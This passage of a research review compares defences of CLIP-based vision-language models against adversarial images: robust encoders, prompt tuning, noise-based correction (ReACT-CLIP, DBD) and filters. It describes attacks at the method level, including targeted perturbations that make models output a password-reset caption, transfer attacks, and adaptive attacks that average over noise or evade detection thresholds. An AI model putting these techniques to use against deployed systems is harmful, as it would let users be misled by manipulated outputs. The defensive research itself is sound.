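Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points of question-answering accuracy. It also beat FARE on unaltered images, where it scored only 4.2 CIDEr points and 2.7 percentage points below CLIP. Its largest loss among the four question-answering datasets was on TextVQA, which asks about text in images. Its accuracy there was 39.0%, compared with 42.9% for CLIP and 31.0% for FARE.

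AdvXLCLIP-L also did better against targeted attacks. These attacks used 10,000 steps of APGD on 25 photographs to try to make each model produce captions such as "Please Reset Your Password". They succeeded almost every time with CLIP's encoder and most of the time at 8/255 with FARE's, but mostly failed with AdvXLCLIP-L.

The study attributes FARE's and Sim-CLIP's weaker results to the requirement to stay close to CLIP. This is plausible in principle because an encoder that has to reproduce CLIP's vectors may have to keep some of the fragile patterns behind them. But FARE and Sim-CLIP were also trained on ImageNet, while the stronger encoders were trained on a far larger web collection. The data may well matter more than the requirement, since the ViT-B/16 encoder, trained only on ImageNet without that requirement, did worse than FARE. ViT-B/16 is also a smaller network, however, so its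 result doesn't settle the question. Its smaller size also makes its poor result weak evidence for the study's claim that captions matter and scale alone is not enough. No encoder in the comparison had large-scale adversarial training without captions.

Retraining the language model does not seem to explain the gap. In a separate experiment, the study fine-tuned the whole language model with each encoder. FARE's score on COCO captions rose to 117.9 on unaltered images but was 46.7 under ordinary APGD at 8/255, slightly below its 48.6 with lighter fine-tuning. AdvXL-G scored 75.6 under the same attack.

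Adding a robust encoder alongside CLIP's gave almost no protection. LLaVA with both AdvXL-G and CLIP scored 125.9 on unaltered COCO images but only 10.9 under APGD at 8/255. The attacker can concentrate on the weaker encoder, and the language model cannot identify which encoder's vectors are corrupt.

### Training the whole model

The same study also applied adversarial training to LLaVA itself, with three PGD steps at 4/255 during instruction tuning, the stage in which the model learns to follow requests. With CLIP's ordinary encoder, this lowered the captioning score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.6%. Both stayed near zero under the strong attack.

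The encoder was frozen in these runs, which probably explains the failure. The projection layer and language model had to produce the right answer from vectors that the attack had already corrupted. A model trained this way can lower its loss by relying less on the image and guessing from the question, which also worsens its performance on unaltered images. The result therefore doesn't show that adversarial training would fail if CLIP's encoder were trained too.

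With AdvXLCLIP-L, whose vectors stayed informative under attack, the extra training raised the captioning score under the strong attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On unaltered pictures, the scores fell to 92.1 and 49.4%, which are 8.2 CIDEr points and 5.1 percentage points below those of an undefended LLaVA. Updating the encoder during this training lowered the captioning score under attack to 35.1. The new training data was tiny compared with what the encoder had already seen, and the updates seem to have eroded some of its robustness.

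Even the best of these models loses more than half of its captioning score and nearly two fifths of its correct answers under adversarial perturbations that most people would not notice.

### Training against an image editor

The attacker in a min-max problem can be a trained model instead of a gradient search over pixels. In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B against an image-editing model that learned to mislead it. In each of three rounds, the editor altered pictures and earned a full reward when the MLLM got the question wrong twice in a row. It earned nothing if a similarity score for each object's region showed that it had changed the objects in the question too much. The MLLM then trained on edited images for which it answered correctly in three to seven of ten attempts, so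 that the examples were neither too easy nor too hard to learn from.

The editor started from examples of added objects, but it also learned to remove objects, replace them and make changes too small to see. Over the three rounds, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 80.3% on VStar, a test of fine visual detail, and from 64.1% to 72.4% on HRBench-4K, which uses high-resolution pictures.

Much of this improvement came from the extra training. Training on the unedited pictures alone raised the scores to 74.8% and 71.8%, nearly the whole gain on HRBench-4K. The VStar percentages fit a test of 238 questions, so the edited pictures account for 13 more correct answers there. The benefit of the edited pictures does seem real, because when Bao and colleagues used them to train four other models, all four beat the versions trained on unedited pictures on both tests, by 1.6 to 4.6 points.

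However, VStar and HRBench contain ordinary pictures, and the main experiments do not include PGD or any other attack with a pixel budget. The method makes a model better at finding small details in cluttered scenes, but this does not establish that the model is also harder to attack. The encoder results above suggest that training on visible edits would not be enough to make it so.

### Prompt tuning and purification

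Test-time defences work on an already trained model. R-TPT, one of the best known, adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image. It makes many altered copies of the image, such as crops and flips, and classifies each one. It then changes the prompt vectors around the class names to make each prediction more certain. Finally, it combines the predictions, giving the most weight to the most reliable copies. An earlier method made the average prediction more certain instead, which can pull the predictions for good copies towards those for copies still affected by the attack.

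Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, tested R-TPT on ten datasets under PGD attacks at 4/255. R-TPT raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 0% to 38.1% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 63.7% to 60.2%. R-TPT's main drawback is speed, since it runs a small optimisation for every image.

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the model makes its prediction. Some methods use a trained network to restore the image. CLIPure, which Fu describes, instead moves CLIP's image embedding towards the region where embeddings of natural images lie. This avoids generating a new image.

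Changing an MLLM's prompt seems to give little protection by itself. Earlier work had reported gains from prompts that warn the model of a possible attack or begin with random text. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* retested such prompts under a stronger attack. They barely helped LLaVA with CLIP's encoder and helped somewhat more with a robust encoder.

### Correction that adapts to the picture

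Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, build on the observation that adversarial pictures react differently to random noise. Slight noise moves their vectors surprisingly little, while stronger noise moves them a lot. ReACT-CLIP adds noise at two levels and measures how far the vector moves each time, d_low and d_high. It then computes the relative increase:

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

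A larger r suggests a stronger attack, so the method uses r to set the amount of noise for the repair, σ = 0.03 + 0.042 r, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For example, σ is 0.051 (about 13 steps out of 255) when r is 0.5, and 0.114 (about 29 steps) when r is 2. The method makes ten copies of the picture with this much noise and averages their vectors. It then moves the original vector towards the average by twice the distance between them.

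This repair could spoil the vector of an ordinary picture, so ReACT-CLIP applies it only when there are signs of an attack. It compares CLIP's class probabilities before and after a mild change to the picture, adds the size of the difference to r, and makes the repair if the sum is at least 0.7. Among pictures that CLIP classified correctly, the rule skipped the repair for 95.4% of the unaltered ones and applied it to 93.2% of those attacked at 1/255.

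The table gives average accuracy over 12 datasets. TTC adds a counter-perturbation to the image. SS-TPT is a newer form of prompt tuning. AOM shifts each image's vector by a fixed rule based on noisy copies of the image.

| Defence | Unaltered | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 43.2% | 26.4% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 54.4% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
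| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| SS-TPT | 63.3% | 55.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% | 13.1% |
| AOM | 50.6% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

ReACT-CLIP's accuracy stays close to 60% at every budget, a sign that the attack was far from the worst case, because a well-run attack should do more damage with a larger budget. With 100 steps of PGD on nine of the datasets, accuracy even rose from 59.0% to 64.3%. The attack was computed on plain CLIP without accounting for the repair, and a larger perturbation only made the pictures easier to detect. Malik and colleagues state this condition and argue that it matches practice, because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what a user has added to it.

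The comparison with TeCoA and FARE is therefore unfair. Their near-zero scores at 8/255 almost certainly come from attacks computed on the retrained encoders, because perturbations made for plain CLIP hardly affect such encoders. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, images perturbed at 8/255 for a CLIP-based LLaVA reduced that model's COCO score to 2.0. A LLaVA with FARE's encoder scored 114.1 on the same images and 117.9 on unaltered ones. Under the attack used on ReACT-CLIP, FARE would probably have kept most of its accuracy too. Fu's conclusion that training-free defences outperform retrained encoders may depend on the same mismatch between attacks.

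### Directional correction

Liu and colleagues' method, DBD, replaces random noise with 31 different changes to the picture, including crops, JPEG compression, blurring and noise. It keeps the 16 resulting vectors that give the most certain predictions. These vectors scatter around the original one when the picture is ordinary, but mostly shift in the same direction when it is adversarial, because each change removes part of the perturbation and the vector moves back towards its position before the attack.

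DBD measures how closely the shifts align by averaging the cosine similarity between each shift and their mean direction. If this average similarity is above 0.8, DBD treats the picture as adversarial and moves the original vector along the mean direction by 2.5 times the average shift. Otherwise, it uses the plain average of the 16 vectors.

On the ten datasets where R-TPT reached 38.1% accuracy under attack, DBD reached 91.3%. DBD's accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 64.1%, so the attack raised it by 27.2 percentage points.

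This happens because the attack used the true labels. Suppose CLIP mistakes a beagle for a basset hound. An attacker who knows the true label still pushes the vector away from "beagle", and reversing that push with a larger step moves the vector past its starting point and into the beagle region. Liu and colleagues correctly present this as evidence that perturbations contain information about the true class, but a defender can't count on attackers to supply that information.

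They also ran the attack with CLIP's own predictions in place of the true labels, which removes the leak and gives a fairer measure. On six datasets, DBD then reached 66.8%, still a very good result against this attacker and just below CLIP's 67.5% on unaltered pictures. R-TPT reached 51.3%. Malik and colleagues instead avoid the leak by leaving a picture unperturbed if CLIP had already misclassified it.

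As with ReACT-CLIP, the attacker in these tests had CLIP's weights but knew nothing of the defence.

### Random noise and image filters

Two findings from 2026 seem to conflict on how much it helps to alter a picture before giving it to the model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* added random noise to pictures that an attacker had perturbed for LLaVA. The noise raised scores from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on unaltered pictures. Jia and colleagues, whose transfer attack made commercial models describe the wrong picture in most attempts, tried six filters on 100 pairs of pictures for each of six models.

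| Filter | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Smoothing by total variation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend (trained purifier) | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO (trained purifier) | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

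The table shows attack success, so lower numbers mean a better defence. The strongest attack, IAU-FOA, still succeeded in more than half of attempts against the best filter. A simple median filter did almost as well as the trained purifiers.

The disagreement has more to do with how the attackers built their perturbations than with what they knew, since Jia and colleagues didn't design their attack around these filters either. The LLaVA attack followed one model's gradients as closely as it could, producing a perturbation that depended on an exact arrangement of pixel values. In that study, adding noise undid part of the damage, raising the cosine similarity between the image vectors of attacked and unaltered pictures from 0.53 to 0.71. With a robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95 and noise changed little.

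A transfer attack can't depend on one exact arrangement, because it has to work on unfamiliar encoders. IAU-FOA also averages its gradients over copies of the picture with different brightness and colour balance. Without those copies, its success on unfiltered pictures fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. A perturbation that survives a change of encoder and lighting is more likely to survive a filter as well. The results for the older attacks in the table fit this explanation, since DISCO removed 53% of M-Attack-v2's successes and 45% of MPCAttack's, but only 31% of IAU-FOA's. Crawford and colleagues' finding that small crops and colour changes mostly disable perturbations specific to one network also fits.

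The perturbation budgets and measures also differ. Jia and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, while the LLaVA attacks used at most 8/255. The LLaVA study measured whether the model recovered the right caption or answer, whereas Jia and colleagues measured whether the model described the attacker's chosen picture. An attack that failed by their measure could still leave the model with a wrong description, so the filters may have restored fewer correct descriptions than the drop in attack success suggests. The filter test also doesn't show how much detail the filters remove from unaltered pictures.

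### Attacks that know the defence

All of these results depend on an attacker who leaves the defence out of the calculation. An adaptive attack puts it in. For a random transformation t, the attacker can't know which noise the system will draw, but can look for a perturbation that works on average:

maximise E over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

At each step, the attack computes the gradient for several copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and follows the average. Filters such as JPEG compression round values, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. For these, the attacker applies the real filter when computing the model's answer but treats it as a smooth function when computing the gradient. Seip and Hein restored much of their attack's strength in the shop experiments by including JPEG compression this way.

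*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested its noise defence against an attack that averages over noise, and the defence still helped considerably. That makes it better supported than the other test-time methods here. But the study says the gains don't extend to fully adaptive attackers with complete access, and it recommends noise only as a practical measure against attackers who lack that access. Averaging over a few noise draws gives a rough gradient, so an attack with more draws and steps could well do more damage.

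ReACT-CLIP and DBD both first decide whether a picture is adversarial, which gives an adaptive attacker an extra step to target. An attacker could add a penalty that keeps ReACT-CLIP's sum below 0.7, so that the repair never starts. Nearly 7% of the pictures attacked at 1/255 already escaped detection without such a penalty. An attacker could also exploit the repair. DBD moves a suspicious vector 2.5 times as far as the average shift, so an attacker who can control the direction of that shift could use the defence to push the vector somewhere new. The defences cannot realistically rely on secrecy, because both groups have released their code.

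Adversarially trained encoders have an advantage, even though their scores look worse. They have no separate defence step for an attacker to bypass, and their scores in the LLaVA experiments come from attacks on the complete defended model. An accuracy of 30% under such an attack is stronger evidence of robustness than 60% or 90% under an attack on a different system. A better attack could still lower that accuracy, but it would have to find a perturbation that a long APGD search missed.

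For this reason, the defences can't be ranked by their accuracy under non-adaptive attacks. PDA, which rewrites the user's question, withstood several adaptive attacks, but those attacks were probably weak. A useful comparison would test each defence with an attack designed against it, give every attack the same compute budget, and check that accuracy falls towards zero as ε grows. If accuracy stays level, the attack has failed and the result is weak evidence about the defence.

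### Use in entity linking

The main experiments with these defences cover classification, captioning and question answering, and none requires a model to choose an entry from a knowledge base. LLM-RetLink has results on entity linking, but it adds retrieved text and does not change the encoder or the image.

The CLIP defences would be easy to try on a dual encoder, with candidate names in place of class names. Results on aircraft models again give the best indication of how the defences would do on similar entities. When the attack used CLIP's own predictions, DBD identified the aircraft 26.3% of the time and R-TPT 18.2%, compared with 27.2% for CLIP on unaltered pictures. DBD therefore seems to preserve fine detail quite well when the attacker doesn't take DBD into account.

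Applying ReACT-CLIP and DBD to an MLLM would take more work because they correct one vector for the whole image, while LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each patch. Both methods also use class probabilities, which an MLLM doesn't produce in the same form, though the probabilities of the candidate indices could replace them. Noise, filters and robust encoders need no such changes, but they risk losing detail. Noise strong enough to disrupt a perturbation may also blur the features that distinguish Doohan's face from Shatner's.

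The 2025 benchmark's released images allow a quick first test, but almost any robust encoder could appear effective on them. Wang and colleagues computed the perturbations on an encoder they don't name, and images perturbed for CLIP barely affected a LLaVA with FARE's encoder. A meaningful test would use new perturbations computed through the defended linker, with its own candidate lists, and would include a targeted attack towards the most similar wrong entry.
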